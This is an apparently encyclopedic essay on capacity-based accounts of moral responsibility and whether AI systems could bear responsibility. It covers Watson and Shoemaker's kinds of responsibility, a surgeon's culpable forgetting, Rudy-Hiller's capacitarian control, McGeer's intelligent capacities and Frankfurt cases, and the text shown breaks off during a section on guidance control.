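# Capacity-based accounts of moral responsibility and whether AI systems can bear responsibility

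## Kinds of responsibility, and what a capacity account claims

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and something the agent has done that makes praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone responsible. On a capacity-based account, a person is responsible because she can recognise moral reasons and act on them, even if she did neither at the time. Proponents developed this account for human beings, largely in debates about free will and the criminal law. More recently, it has come up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI).

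*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) describes the worry that when a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm, its designers and users may have lacked the control over its behaviour, or the knowledge of it, needed to be responsible. If the system cannot be responsible either, nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Whether an AI system could fill it depends partly on which of several kinds of responsibility is missing.

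### Five senses of "responsible"

Altehenger and colleagues give an example that helps separate kinds of responsibility. Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, while Babila steps on it, causing the same pain, because she wants to hurt you.

Both women are causally responsible for the pain because each caused it. A falling branch could be causally responsible in the same way. But someone can be causally responsible without being morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect.

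Legal liability concerns what a court may impose. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on mental conditions. A person escapes punishment if, for example, she was unconscious or mistaken about the physical consequences of her movements. Babila could face a charge, though Abegail probably could not. Civil liability, where the usual remedy is compensation, covers more cases. Negligence means causing harm by taking less care than one should have, and Greenberg notes in *What does it say about me* that it is a ground of civil liability but only to a limited extent of criminal liability. A legislature could therefore make a company pay for what its AI system does without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

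The other senses are moral ones. Gary Watson separated two of them in a 1996 paper, "Two Faces of Responsibility". The first is attributability. As Levy summarizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Babila's act is attributable to her because it shows her to be cruel, whereas Abegail's shows nothing about Abegail. The second, accountability, involves sanctions and demands, so it raises a question of fairness. If Babila grew up among people who taught her that hurting strangers is funny, the cruelty is still hers. But Watson allowed that if a person's circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for a standard, others may have reason to go easier on her when they hold her to it.

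David Shoemaker added answerability, first in the article *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and then at length in the 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert's (2016) review, which has the same title as the book, explains answerability by imagining that someone asks Babila why she did something instead of not doing it. The question is appropriate only if she can see the considerations against doing it as reasons. Shoemaker ties each kind of responsibility to its own set of reactions, roughly disdain for bad character, disapproval of bad judgement, and anger at a lack of regard. A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. A psychopath may merit disdain for his cruelty but not anger, because being angry at someone involves demanding that they take up the victim's point of view, which he cannot do. Some adults with mild intellectual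 disabilities are accountable without being answerable, because they judge poorly but can feel what they have done to someone.

Angela Smith (2012) rejected this split in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that defended a unified account. Attributionists hold that anyone who meets the conditions for attributability is already open to blame in the full sense. If they are right, an AI system whose conduct really expressed indifference to people would be accountable for it without meeting any further condition, whereas on Watson and Shoemaker's view it might be open only to disdain. Altehenger and colleagues work from Watson and Shoemaker's view. They argue that some existing or near-future systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, but they make no such claim for the other senses.

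### Excuse and exemption

There are two ways of not being to blame for an act. Abegail has an excuse, since she is the sort of being one can blame, but she is not to blame for this act because she was pushed. Other beings are exempt, meaning they are not responsible agents at all, or not for the time being. The distinction goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", and the two labels come from Watson.

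Murray illustrates exemption with a dinner in *Responsibility and Vigilance*. Josie, an infant, spills food on the carpet. Chuckie, a puppy who is not yet house-trained, relieves herself on it. Paul, your adult roommate, throws a full plate at the wall. Nobody blames Josie or Chuckie, and nobody needs to hear their side first. Paul is to blame unless he has an excuse. Strawson thought that people take an "objective attitude" towards exempt beings, regarding them as things "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Engineers already take this attitude towards a model that misbehaves, and they also speak of training it.

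The question about AI is mainly one of exemption. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because the patient typed in the wrong weight. The false information would be a good excuse, but excuses apply only to beings that can be blamed. So we first need to know whether the chatbot belongs with Paul or with Josie and Chuckie. Showing that the chatbot acts does little to answer this. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers act on purpose but are not moral agents in this sense, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. An AI system could also act on purpose and still be exempt.

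### The capacity account

What does Paul have that Josie and Chuckie lack? Murray's answer is a set of abilities, which he sorts into two classes. Some are abilities of awareness, such as perception and foresight, and a person needs them to notice reasons and weigh them against each other. The rest are abilities of self-governance, which bring conduct into line with the reasons noticed. A capacity account generalises from this answer:

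An agent is morally responsible for what she does when she has the general abilities to recognise moral reasons and to act on them, and a fair opportunity to use those abilities, whether or not she uses them.

A fair opportunity means circumstances that do not seriously hinder the use of the abilities. Many writers call the abilities themselves reasons-responsiveness.

Much of this comes from Hart. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) says the core of Hart's work is an idea at least as old as Aristotle, that people are answerable for their actions provided they have the cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on the action and the volitional capacity to direct their own behaviour. Hart also counted capacity among the ordinary meanings of "responsible". *Hart on Responsibility* lists the others as role (the captain is responsible for his passengers), cause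 and liability. Capacity theorists go further and base moral responsibility itself on capacity.

The main defenders after Hart are Susan Wolf, R. Jay Wallace, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Dana Nelkin, David Brink, Manuel Vargas and Fernando Rudy-Hiller. Capacity accounts differ on whether responsibility depends on exercising the relevant capacities as well as possessing them. In Murray's formulation, agents are responsible in virtue of both. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, published under the name Rudy, Rudy-Hiller holds that possession is what matters and that a person can be fully in control, in the sense relevant to blame, of something she never thought about.

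The difference affects how well the account stands up to criticism. Murray reports an objection from John Doris, which draws on psychological research suggesting that unnoticed features of a situation often influence people's decisions. Doris argues that if responsibility requires the kind of self-control capacity theorists describe, then people are rarely responsible, which is hard to believe. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a person must exercise the relevant abilities in each act. It is less serious for Rudy-Hiller, because a person can still have an ability when something unnoticed interferes with it on one occasion. He still has to say how much interference deprives someone of a fair opportunity, and he accepts that situations can significantly impair people's moral abilities.

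### Having an ability and using it

Capacity accounts rely on the idea that an agent can have an ability without using it. A trained pianist on a long flight has the general ability to play the piano, although there is no piano on board. When she sits down at her piano at home, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from playing. If she reads the newspaper there instead, she still has both abilities but is using neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific ability in this way, and notes that philosophers dispute which is more basic.

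Kittle (2022) points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that an ability can be "general" in two senses. A person may keep it when she has no opportunity to use it, as a pianist does on a flight, or she may be able to use it in a wide range of circumstances. A pianist who can play only on her own piano, with nobody listening, has an ability that is general in the first sense but not the second. Capacity theorists need both kinds of generality. An ability to recognise moral reasons only when a problem is phrased in a certain way would be a poor basis for blame.

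The encyclopedia entry on abilities also reserves the word "ability" for agents, because an ability relates an agent to an action. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but it has no ability to break. Anyone who says that a machine has unused moral abilities in this strict sense therefore assumes that it is an agent.

### Agency-based views

Some philosophers would examine that assumption first. On agency-based views, responsibility for an act depends first on being its author, and having certain abilities is not enough to make anyone an author. These views take three main forms, which differ on what authorship is.

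One form is choice among alternatives, where the agent had more than one course open to her and chose this one. Another is the power to refrain, which requires that the agent could have left the thing undone, whether or not she ever compared it with anything else. This is a two-way power because being able to do something includes being able not to do it. Acid can dissolve zinc, but it cannot avoid dissolving it when the zinc goes in. The third form is commitment. An act belongs to the agent who stands behind it and takes on what comes with it, for instance by being prepared to defend it or, failing that, to take it back.

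The border with capacity accounts is not always sharp. As Kittle reads her, Wolf holds that free will requires both the skills and capacities needed to do otherwise and the absence of anything that prevents their use. Together these amount to a specific ability to act differently, which is close to a two-way power. By contrast, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza set aside "regulative control", the dual power to do an act or freely do something else, and asked only that the agent guide what she actually does. The two approaches differ most clearly over lapses. A person who forgets a promise has made no choice and committed herself to nothing, yet she had the abilities she needed to remember it.

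### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in a deployed model, so conversations do not change them.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token *i* with score *z_i* is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. The temperature *T* is a setting outside the network; when it is low, the most likely token is nearly always chosen. A program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

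The loop stops when the program draws a special end-of-text token, which is part of the vocabulary and has its own probability at each step. The operator can also set a maximum length.

The network produces only probabilities for the next token. To let a model search the web or delete a file, developers train it to write requests in an agreed format and add software that detects them. The software checks each request against any permissions the operator has set, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the network uses to compute its next token.

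## The surgeon who forgot to check the chart: abilities left unused

Gideon Rosen's 2004 paper "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" uses the case of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a patient with type A blood. The mistake can kill him because his immune system will attack the donated cells. She is wrong about his blood type only because she neglected to double-check his chart just before surgery. Standard practice requires this check, and a recent update to the chart would have shown her the correct type.

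Most people would blame the surgeon, and few would excuse her because she never thought about the chart. Rosen argued that this kind of ignorance usually is an excuse. Capacity theorists want to keep the ordinary verdict, so they have to explain how someone can be to blame for a failure she neither chose nor noticed.

### Why a volitionist would excuse her

Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy are volitionists, who trace all blame back to a moment when somebody knowingly did wrong. Their argument relies on a distinction between direct and indirect control. A person controls something indirectly if she controls it only by controlling something else, as she controls tomorrow's hangover through what she drinks tonight. Blame can be direct or indirect in the same way.

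"Ignorance" has a special meaning here too. The surgeon may know the rule about charts perfectly well, and she would recite it if a student asked. But if the rule is not in her mind when she orders the blood, she counts as ignorant of it, because she is unaware of it at the time. Rudy-Hiller, who rejects the volitionist argument, reconstructs it from five assumptions:

1. A person is to blame for a wrong she does in ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
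2. She is directly to blame only for what she directly controls.
3. Nobody directly controls her own ignorance.
4. She can control it only by carrying out duties to inform herself, such as checking a chart.
5. People who neglect these duties usually do not realise that they are neglecting them.

The surgeon harmed her patient without knowing his blood type, so she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not knowing. Since she had no direct control over her ignorance, any blame for it must come from neglecting a duty, here the duty to check the chart. But she forgot the chart and was unaware that she was neglecting anything, so the volitionist asks whether she is to blame for being unaware. Perhaps she is forgetful and should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she forgot to ask, the volitionist must then ask whether she is to blame for forgetting that.

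The search succeeds only if it reaches a moment when she knew that she ought to take some precaution but didn't. Zimmerman adds that she must have foreseen what would follow. Suppose that the evening before, she thought "I'll forget that chart unless I ask someone to remind me", knew that she should ask, and did not bother. She is then to blame for not asking, and because of that, for everything that resulted. If there was no such moment, and no further precaution that she ought to have taken, she is blameless. Rosen concluded that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act that goes against the agent's own judgement of what she ought to do.

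If he is right, blame is very rarely justified. Most wrongdoers believe at the time that what they are doing is acceptable on the whole. Even someone who seems to act against her better judgement may have briefly persuaded herself that just this once it does not matter. Rosen took this possibility from Richard Holton, who calls it a judgement shift, and inferred that we are rarely if ever justified in blaming anyone. Levy went further and argued that not even akratic acts can be an original source of blame. Zimmerman did not endorse general scepticism, though Rudy-Hiller thinks it is only a small step from his argument.

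Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up one of the assumptions. Some philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, deny that blame for ignorant wrongdoing requires blame for the ignorance. Rudy-Hiller accepts this requirement but rejects the claim that nobody directly controls their own ignorance.

### Control over what one forgets

Volitionists find that claim obvious, and Rudy-Hiller suggests that this is because of how they understand control. For them, a person directly controls only what she does or omits intentionally, in full awareness of its moral significance. Remembering is not something people do intentionally. A surgeon can pause and ask herself whether she has missed anything, but the thought of the chart then comes to her or it doesn't. So the volitionist conception of control puts ignorance beyond direct control almost by definition. He proposes a different conception, which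 he calls capacitarian control:

A person *S* has direct control over *φ* if and only if *S* has the awareness-related and moral abilities needed to bring *φ* about and a fair opportunity to use them.

The letter *φ* can stand for an action or an omission, but also for remembering or noticing something.

The awareness-related abilities are much like the abilities of awareness on Murray's list. Some are active, like turning one's attention to a question or keeping it there. Others, like noticing that a folder is still closed, are not abilities to do anything intentionally, and these usually fail when people forget. The chart has to occur to the surgeon before she orders the blood, and she has to see that not having read it is a reason to wait.

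The moral abilities are the abilities to recognise moral reasons and respond to them. Recognising them may take emotional capacities, such as empathy. The surgeon has to grasp that her patient's safety gives her a moral reason to check the chart, and she has to be able to act on that reason by reading it. Responding also includes taking precautions against one's own ignorance.

The fair opportunity condition comes from Hart's 1962 essay defending punishment for negligence. Hart asked whether a careless defendant had failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether he could have taken them with the capacities he actually had. Punishing someone who could not have taken them would be unfair. Brink and Nelkin developed the idea in "Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility" (2013), dividing responsibility into normative competence,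 which covers cognitive and volitional capacities, and situational control, which covers the circumstances. A person who lacks either has not had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Rudy-Hiller uses "fair opportunity" for the circumstances alone.

He anticipates the objection that this doesn't specify how much interference is too much, and replies that people already know the relevant kinds from familiar excuses, such as coercion, extraordinary distraction and extreme mental fatigue. That is a fair answer for clear cases, but it helps little with the surgeon who is merely quite tired.

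He also admits that he has no decisive argument against the older, volitionist conception of control. He offers a way to avoid Rosen's scepticism for people who find it hard to accept. Someone content to conclude that hardly anyone is ever to blame can therefore keep the volitionist conception. For everyone else, the argument shows that scepticism does not follow just from the claims that blame requires control and that most wrongdoing is ignorant.

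### The presumption of ability

Rudy-Hiller thinks we may assume, without gathering evidence first, that the surgeon had abilities she was not using. When a seemingly normal adult fails to do something, the default assumption is that she had the relevant abilities and a fair opportunity to use them. He compares this to the view that we may believe what a stranger tells us unless we have some reason for doubt. Whether such a default could ever apply to a machine is a separate question.

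Three kinds of evidence can defeat the presumption. The first is evidence of impairment, such as memory damage from a neurological disease. The second is the surgeon's record in similar situations, since she may forget the chart nearly every time. The third is evidence about the situation, and his example is a surgeon in an underfunded hospital who is completely exhausted on her third consecutive 12-hour shift.

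A record of forgetting charts does not automatically excuse the surgeon. If she knows that she forgets them, she may have a further duty to ask colleagues for reminders, and she may be to blame for neglecting it. If she forgets this duty too, along with every other precaution, we may begin to doubt that she has the abilities at all. Even then, the reason she forgets matters, and if she has stopped caring about her job, the record counts against her.

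### Rested, and on a third 12-hour shift

Suppose first that the surgeon has slept well. Her memory is sound, she normally checks charts, and no other patient nearby is having a heart attack. Nothing defeats the presumption, so she had direct control over remembering and checking the chart, and she is directly to blame for both failures. She could not have learned the patient's blood type without reading the chart, so her blame for not knowing it, and for the harm, derives from her blame for not checking.

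The volitionist will object that the surgeon did not know she was omitting anything. If some further precaution could have prevented her from forgetting, the regress continues, and if none could have, her forgetting was nobody's fault. Rudy-Hiller answers that she can be blamed for forgetting even without an earlier failure, because she could have remembered and had no excuse for not doing so. This ends the regress. He allows that she is less blameworthy than a surgeon who knowingly skipped the check.

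His example of Jill, who is baking for her five-year-old's party, isolates this step. Another parent tells her on the phone that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill hangs up, turns to other tasks, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake. She could have hung a warning sign above the oven, but a reasonably prudent person with one allergy to keep in mind would rely on her memory, so the blame can't be traced back to a neglected precaution. Most people would think Jill is to blame when the girl goes into anaphylactic shock, and if they are right, she is to blame for forgetting.

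Suppose the surgeon is on her third 12-hour shift. She still has the general ability to remember charts, and will show it again once she has slept, so she remains a responsible agent. But exhaustion makes that ability much harder to use, so she lacks a fair opportunity to use it and has an excuse for forgetting. The excuse may not cover everything she did that day. If she could tell how tired she was and a colleague was free, perhaps she ought to have asked him to go through the chart with her. If the hospital had nobody to spare, it may be more appropriate to hold whoever drew up the rota responsible.

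A volitionist could judge the two surgeons the other way round. On this view, the rested surgeon is blameless unless she knowingly breached a duty earlier. The exhausted surgeon is more likely to have thought that she was in no state to operate unaided and carried on anyway, which would be the akratic act that the volitionist requires for blame. Most people would find it odd if fatigue made her easier to blame, but it is less odd given that she would be to blame for ignoring her fatigue. A capacity theorist could also blame her for that.

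### What makes it true that she could have remembered?

So far the capacity theorist has relied on the claim that the rested surgeon could have remembered. Not every account of responsibility requires that a person could have done otherwise (Nelkin requires it for blame but not for praise, and Fischer and Ravizza for neither), but Rudy-Hiller's verdict depends on it. What fact about the surgeon makes it true that she could have remembered, given that she did not?

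According to an analysis that goes back to G. E. Moore, a person can do something if trying would lead her to do it. This works fairly well for lifting a suitcase but not for remembering a chart. Someone who has forgotten the chart cannot try to remember it, because to try she must already have thought of it.

Michael Smith, in *Rational Capacities*, looked for a better account of the difference between lacking a capacity and having one without using it. Hieronymi (2007) sets out and then criticises his reasoning in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*. Smith begins with John, who cannot answer a question someone asks him during a philosophical argument. In one version, Ignorant John finds the answer only by going home and reading about it. In another, the answer comes to Blanking John on the drive home and he thinks "Of course!" Blanking John seems to have been able to answer all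 along.

Blanking John can seem to have the capacity to answer even if he was further from answering than Ignorant John. Philosophers measure this distance by how much the actual world differs from the nearest possible world, or complete way things could have gone, in which he answers. Suppose Blanking John went blank because a scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than curing Ignorant John's ignorance, yet Blanking John still seems to have the capacity, so the difference between the two can't just be that he came closer to answering. Smith therefore tries comparing only the relevant properties of their brains. That fails because of Fluky John, to whom the answer occurs out of nowhere, leaving him puzzled about where it came from. A tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might have produced the same fluke, but that would not show that he was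 able to answer.

Smith concludes that a capacity shows itself across a whole range of possibilities, so no single one is enough to establish it. Blanking John would have answered if the question had come a minute later, or in different words, or with slightly different content, whereas Ignorant John and Fluky John would mostly have failed. Smith adds that some common structure in John must explain his success across the range. A separate quirk for each wording of the question would not amount to a capacity.

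By this test, the surgeon could have remembered to check the chart if she would have remembered on most similar occasions, such as with the chart on the other side of the bed or the operation an hour earlier, and if one underlying habit of checking explains this. An exhausted surgeon is harder to classify. Her fatigue is partly a condition of her brain, so if we hold that condition fixed, she forgets across the whole range of similar occasions and lacks the capacity, at least for that evening. Rudy-Hiller would say instead that she has the ability but no fair opportunity to use it, which also gives her an excuse.

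### The dispositional analysis

Smith's proposal resembles a well-known account of fragility, on which a glass is fragile because its structure would make it break if dropped. Philosophers who model abilities on dispositions such as fragility are called new dispositionalists. One attraction of the model is that nobody finds it mysterious that a glass can be fragile without breaking.

*Free Will and Abilities to Act*, by Clarke, examines a detailed version by Kadri Vihvelin. Her "wide ability" is close to a specific ability, since it requires favourable surroundings. A narrow ability depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties, but it takes more than skill, so a guitarist who is fast asleep lacks the narrow ability to play. Vihvelin holds that narrow abilities are dispositions or bundles of them. Something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property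 that, together with the stimulus, would cause that response in a suitable proportion of test cases where it kept that property. Test cases exclude anything that would hide the disposition, such as packing material inside a vase, or imitate it, such as a bomb that is attached to a brick and goes off when someone hits the brick.

Clarke finds several faults with this analysis. Anyone who applies it must already know what fragility is, because a test case for fragility must contain nothing that hides or imitates it. There may also be infinitely many cases in which the vase breaks and infinitely many in which it does not, which would make it unclear what a "suitable proportion" is. The analysis also implies that soft-boiled eggs have a disposition to bounce, since an egg that kept its shape and mass when dropped on the floor would bounce. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, likewise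 concludes that new dispositionalism fails as a general account of abilities.

A capacity theorist could accept most of these problems. Her view requires that the surgeon could have remembered, which could be true even if nobody can say exactly what "could" means. Clarke's more troubling point is that someone can be skilled and alert, with everything she needs in front of her, and still may not control whether she uses her ability.

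Hieronymi makes a similar point against Smith with the example of a heart attack. Suppose she has one, but because of the structure of her cardiovascular system, she would not have had one in most similar situations. By Smith's test she had the capacity not to have it, but it hardly follows that having it was up to her. Hieronymi also notes that Smith allows the explanation of a culpable failure to end with the fact that the person "simply blanked", with nothing more to add except brain science. If blame is a kind of punishment, it seems cruel to inflict it on someone who had no means of avoiding the blank.

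Perhaps blame is a change in how we relate to someone who has failed to take others properly into account, rather than a punishment. Hieronymi thinks that Smith's condition then makes even less sense. If a reckless drinker would have thought better of it on almost any other evening, we might reasonably treat it as a lapse and make less of it, but we have reason to be wary of one who would think the same way every time. The surgeon's case shows how awkward this is, because the more reliably she checks charts, the better our evidence that she could have checked this one, and the less we can infer from her failure about her attitude to patients.

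Rudy-Hiller can reply that he never claimed the surgeon's lapse revealed a bad attitude. On his account, people of excellent character can be to blame for forgetting. This reply avoids the problem, but he then needs another reason why forgetting through bad luck should count against her.

### The hard problem and intelligent capacities

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit call this difficulty the hard problem of responsibility. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, explains it by returning to the example of the glass. When a fragile glass falls on a hard floor and does not break, we attribute this to chance. Suppose a person who can respond to moral reasons fails to do so, and nothing prevented her. If chance explains the failure, she does not seem responsible for it. If laziness explains it, we can ask whether she could have overcome her laziness. If she could not, we are blaming her for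 something she could not help. If she could, her failure to overcome it needs explaining in turn. Some philosophers would credit her with a special causal power that she chose not to use, but McGeer finds that too mysterious to accept.

McGeer keeps asking what the surgeon was able to do about her failure, much as volitionists keep asking what the surgeon knew. This is uncomfortably close to the regress that capacity theorists set out to stop.

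McGeer's solution is to model moral abilities on skills, like playing chess or climbing mountains, rather than on fragility. She takes this idea from Gilbert Ryle, who called such skills intelligent capacities. Skills come in degrees, improve with practice and feedback, and decay without them, as many people find when they try to speak a language they knew in childhood. Fragility is different because a glass stays fragile without practice. McGeer argues that responding to moral reasons is a social skill because it involves understanding norms that people work out together and keep revising. The feedback that develops it therefore has to come from other people, and much of it takes the form of resentment, indignation and gratitude.

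On her view, blame helps produce the sensitivity it demands. When the surgeon's colleagues are angry with her, they call on her to explain herself and, if she has no excuse, to do better. If all goes well, she feels remorse, they see that she has understood, and she becomes more careful. So a responsible agent must be someone whom this kind of exchange can make more sensitive to such reasons, but she need not have been about to remember the chart. When her colleagues say "You could have done otherwise," they are telling her that she has the ability and urging her to use it, more than they are describing possible worlds.

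McGeer recognises that this changes what it means to deserve blame. To deserve it is now to deserve feedback that treats one as able to improve. She thinks people with this capacity do deserve such feedback, because withholding it would fail to respect them as persons. She again argues in *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* (2024) that dispositionalism faces a fatal normative objection, and again offers intelligent capacities as the alternative.

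McGeer's account explains why it makes sense to blame a competent surgeon for forgetting to check the chart, but less clearly why she deserves the blame. If she were dying and would never treat or wrong anyone again, the patient's family could still be justified in resenting her, even though their resentment could hardly develop her abilities any further. Openness to feedback also doesn't distinguish the rested surgeon from the exhausted one, since both can learn from an angry colleague. McGeer leaves room for excuses, but these still have to come from a theory of fair opportunity.

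### Objections and replies

Clarke agrees that the surgeon can be to blame for not checking the chart, even though she did not realise that she was omitting anything. But he denies that she can be directly to blame for failing to remember it. One argument for his view starts from the principle that a person ought to do something only if she can. If "can" covers only what she can do or refrain from doing intentionally, she cannot have had an obligation to remember.

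Rudy-Hiller accepts the principle but thinks that "can" covers more than this. In his view, when the thought of the chart comes to the surgeon at the right time, she is exercising her agency even though she did not summon the thought. He supports this by tying "can" to the kind of control that makes people blameworthy, which he takes to be capacitarian control. Anyone who doubts capacitarian control will therefore doubt his reply. A better reason to resist Clarke is that his position looks unstable. If the surgeon is not to blame for forgetting, and forgetting is the only reason she did not check, it is hard to see how she could be to blame for not checking.

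William FitzPatrick argued in 2008 that ignorance can be blameworthy when the person could reasonably have been expected to take steps against it. Levy replied that we can reasonably expect someone to do only what she could do rationally, for reasons that seem good to her at the time. When the surgeon is about to order the blood, nothing she is thinking about gives her a reason to stop. If the chart had suddenly come to mind, that would have been luck, so we cannot demand it of her.

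In one sense of "expect", this is too strict. Patients expect surgeons to remember routine checks, and they are nearly always right to. Levy could answer that this is only a prediction, and that predicting an action is different from being entitled to demand it. But people remember few things in a day by reasoning. If we could demand only what a person can reason her way to from what is already on her mind, we could not ask a friend to remember a birthday. The capacity theorist can add that the surgeon's memory is not a matter of luck when training and long habit explain why it usually works. But that does not explain the occasion on which it failed, and there Levy's objection becomes part of the hard problem.

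In 2025 Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, challenged Brink's account with a different kind of ignorance, not knowing that what one is doing is wrong. A surgeon might remember the chart but sincerely believe there is nothing wrong with leaving it closed, because her teachers taught her that checking it again insults the nurses who keep it. On Brink's view, her responsibility depends on whether she had the capacity and a fair opportunity to see that she was mistaken. Husak has long held that, other things being equal, someone who does not know she is doing wrong is less blameworthy than someone who does, and he doubts that an unused capacity to know better makes the two equally blameworthy.

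Rudy-Hiller also thinks that knowing wrongdoing is worse, and a capacity theorist can accept that bad teaching reduced the surgeon's opportunity to learn better. The two sides disagree about whether she deserves any blame after allowing for her sincerity and training. Rudy-Hiller's account does not settle this, because he restricts it to ignorance of facts, like a patient's blood type. A capacity theorist who extends it to moral ignorance has to explain how the surgeon could have come to doubt what everyone around her believed. If even one colleague had once told her why the second check exists, she had a reason to doubt that belief.

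## Frankfurt's case: an agent who could not have done otherwise

On Rudy-Hiller's account, the rested surgeon is to blame because she could have remembered the chart. Most people accept the general idea behind this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reads familiar excuses such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice" as appeals to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.

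Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this principle is false. Almost everyone accepted it at the time, even philosophers who disagreed about almost everything else about free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Many philosophers think that if determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise, and the principle would then imply that nobody is ever responsible. If the principle is false, that argument fails.

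### Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the action. If he would have given in to the threat but in fact acts only on his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks the threat makes no difference to his responsibility. An objector can reply that Jones could still have done otherwise in this second version, by defying the threat and accepting the penalty.

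To avoid this reply, Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Frankfurt doesn't specify the action, but it could be stealing a purse from a coat in a café. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against stealing the purse, he will make sure that Jones decides to steal it and does so. He might use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers may choose any method they think would rule out doing otherwise. A machine or even natural forces could take Black's place. In the end, Jones decides for his own reasons to steal the purse, and Black does nothing.

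Jones could not have done otherwise, because he would have stolen the purse whatever he was inclined to do. Yet it would be odd to excuse him for that reason, since he would have stolen the same purse in the same way if Black had not been there.

Frankfurt concludes that a circumstance can make an action unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Usually a circumstance that does one also does the other. A compulsion, for example, removes a person's alternatives and also drives him to act. We accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume that it explains what the person did, but it doesn't explain what Jones did. Frankfurt therefore proposes a different principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Because of the word "only", the principle allows that people may be responsible even if determinism is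 true. Someone who had to act as he did may also have done it because he really wanted to, and then he may be responsible.

### How does Black know?

Black needs some way of telling what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Black could rely on a twitch, because Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. This seems to leave Jones with an alternative, since he could have shown the opposite sign.

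Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, thinks this alternative is too slight to matter. If Jones was not responsible because he had no alternatives at all, Fischer argues, then adding the possibility of an involuntary blush that would have made Black intervene could not make him responsible. He compares believing that it could to believing in alchemy. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace complained that he was simply decreeing which alternatives count. Fischer admits that he is relying on intuition, but the intuition is a good one. People who say that Jones could have done otherwise mean that he could have left the purse alone, and an involuntary blush is not a way of doing that.

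The best-known defence of the principle is a dilemma that David Widerker and Carl Ginet put forward in the mid-1990s. Either the sign guarantees what Jones will decide or it doesn't. If it does, his decision to steal the purse was settled before he made it. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt cannot just assume that he is. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones might have shown the sign that he was about to steal and then decided against it at the last moment. Black would have seen the sign and not intervened, so Jones could have done otherwise.

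Frankfurt had partly anticipated this dilemma. He wrote that any decision has earlier and later phases with causal relations between them, and that nothing in his example requires still earlier events to determine the early phases. Most of the example therefore does not depend on determinism. But the dilemma concerns the last step, from the twitch to the decision, and he does not say whether that step could have gone the other way.

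Some philosophers have responded by redesigning the case. In a version that Alfred Mele and David Robb published in 1998, Black doesn't need to predict anything. He starts a process in the thief's brain that will make him decide to steal at a certain moment unless he decides to steal at that moment on his own. The thief's own deliberation is not determined, and he decides on his own, so the other process has no effect. Critics question whether two processes in one brain could be kept separate like this. Fischer instead allows that determinism may hold in the example. He argues that even then, if Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He then asks separately whether determinism threatens responsibility in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt said in 2006 that his main aim had been to distinguish making an action unavoidable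 from bringing it about.

The dilemma is a serious obstacle to using the case of Jones and Black to persuade someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility. It matters less to Fischer, Ravizza and Nelkin, who all think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, and so can accept that the sign guarantees the decision. They disagree about whether Jones, with Black watching, was able to leave the purse alone in the sense that matters for blame.

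### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that the agent in Frankfurt's case could not have done otherwise and is responsible anyway. Fischer had distinguished two kinds of control, and in *Responsibility and Self Expression* (1999) he wrote that a person can be in control of his behaviour (guidance control) without having control over it (regulative control), which requires real access to alternatives. Fischer's example is a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls. She guides the car to the right, even if her instructor would have made it go right had she tried to turn left.

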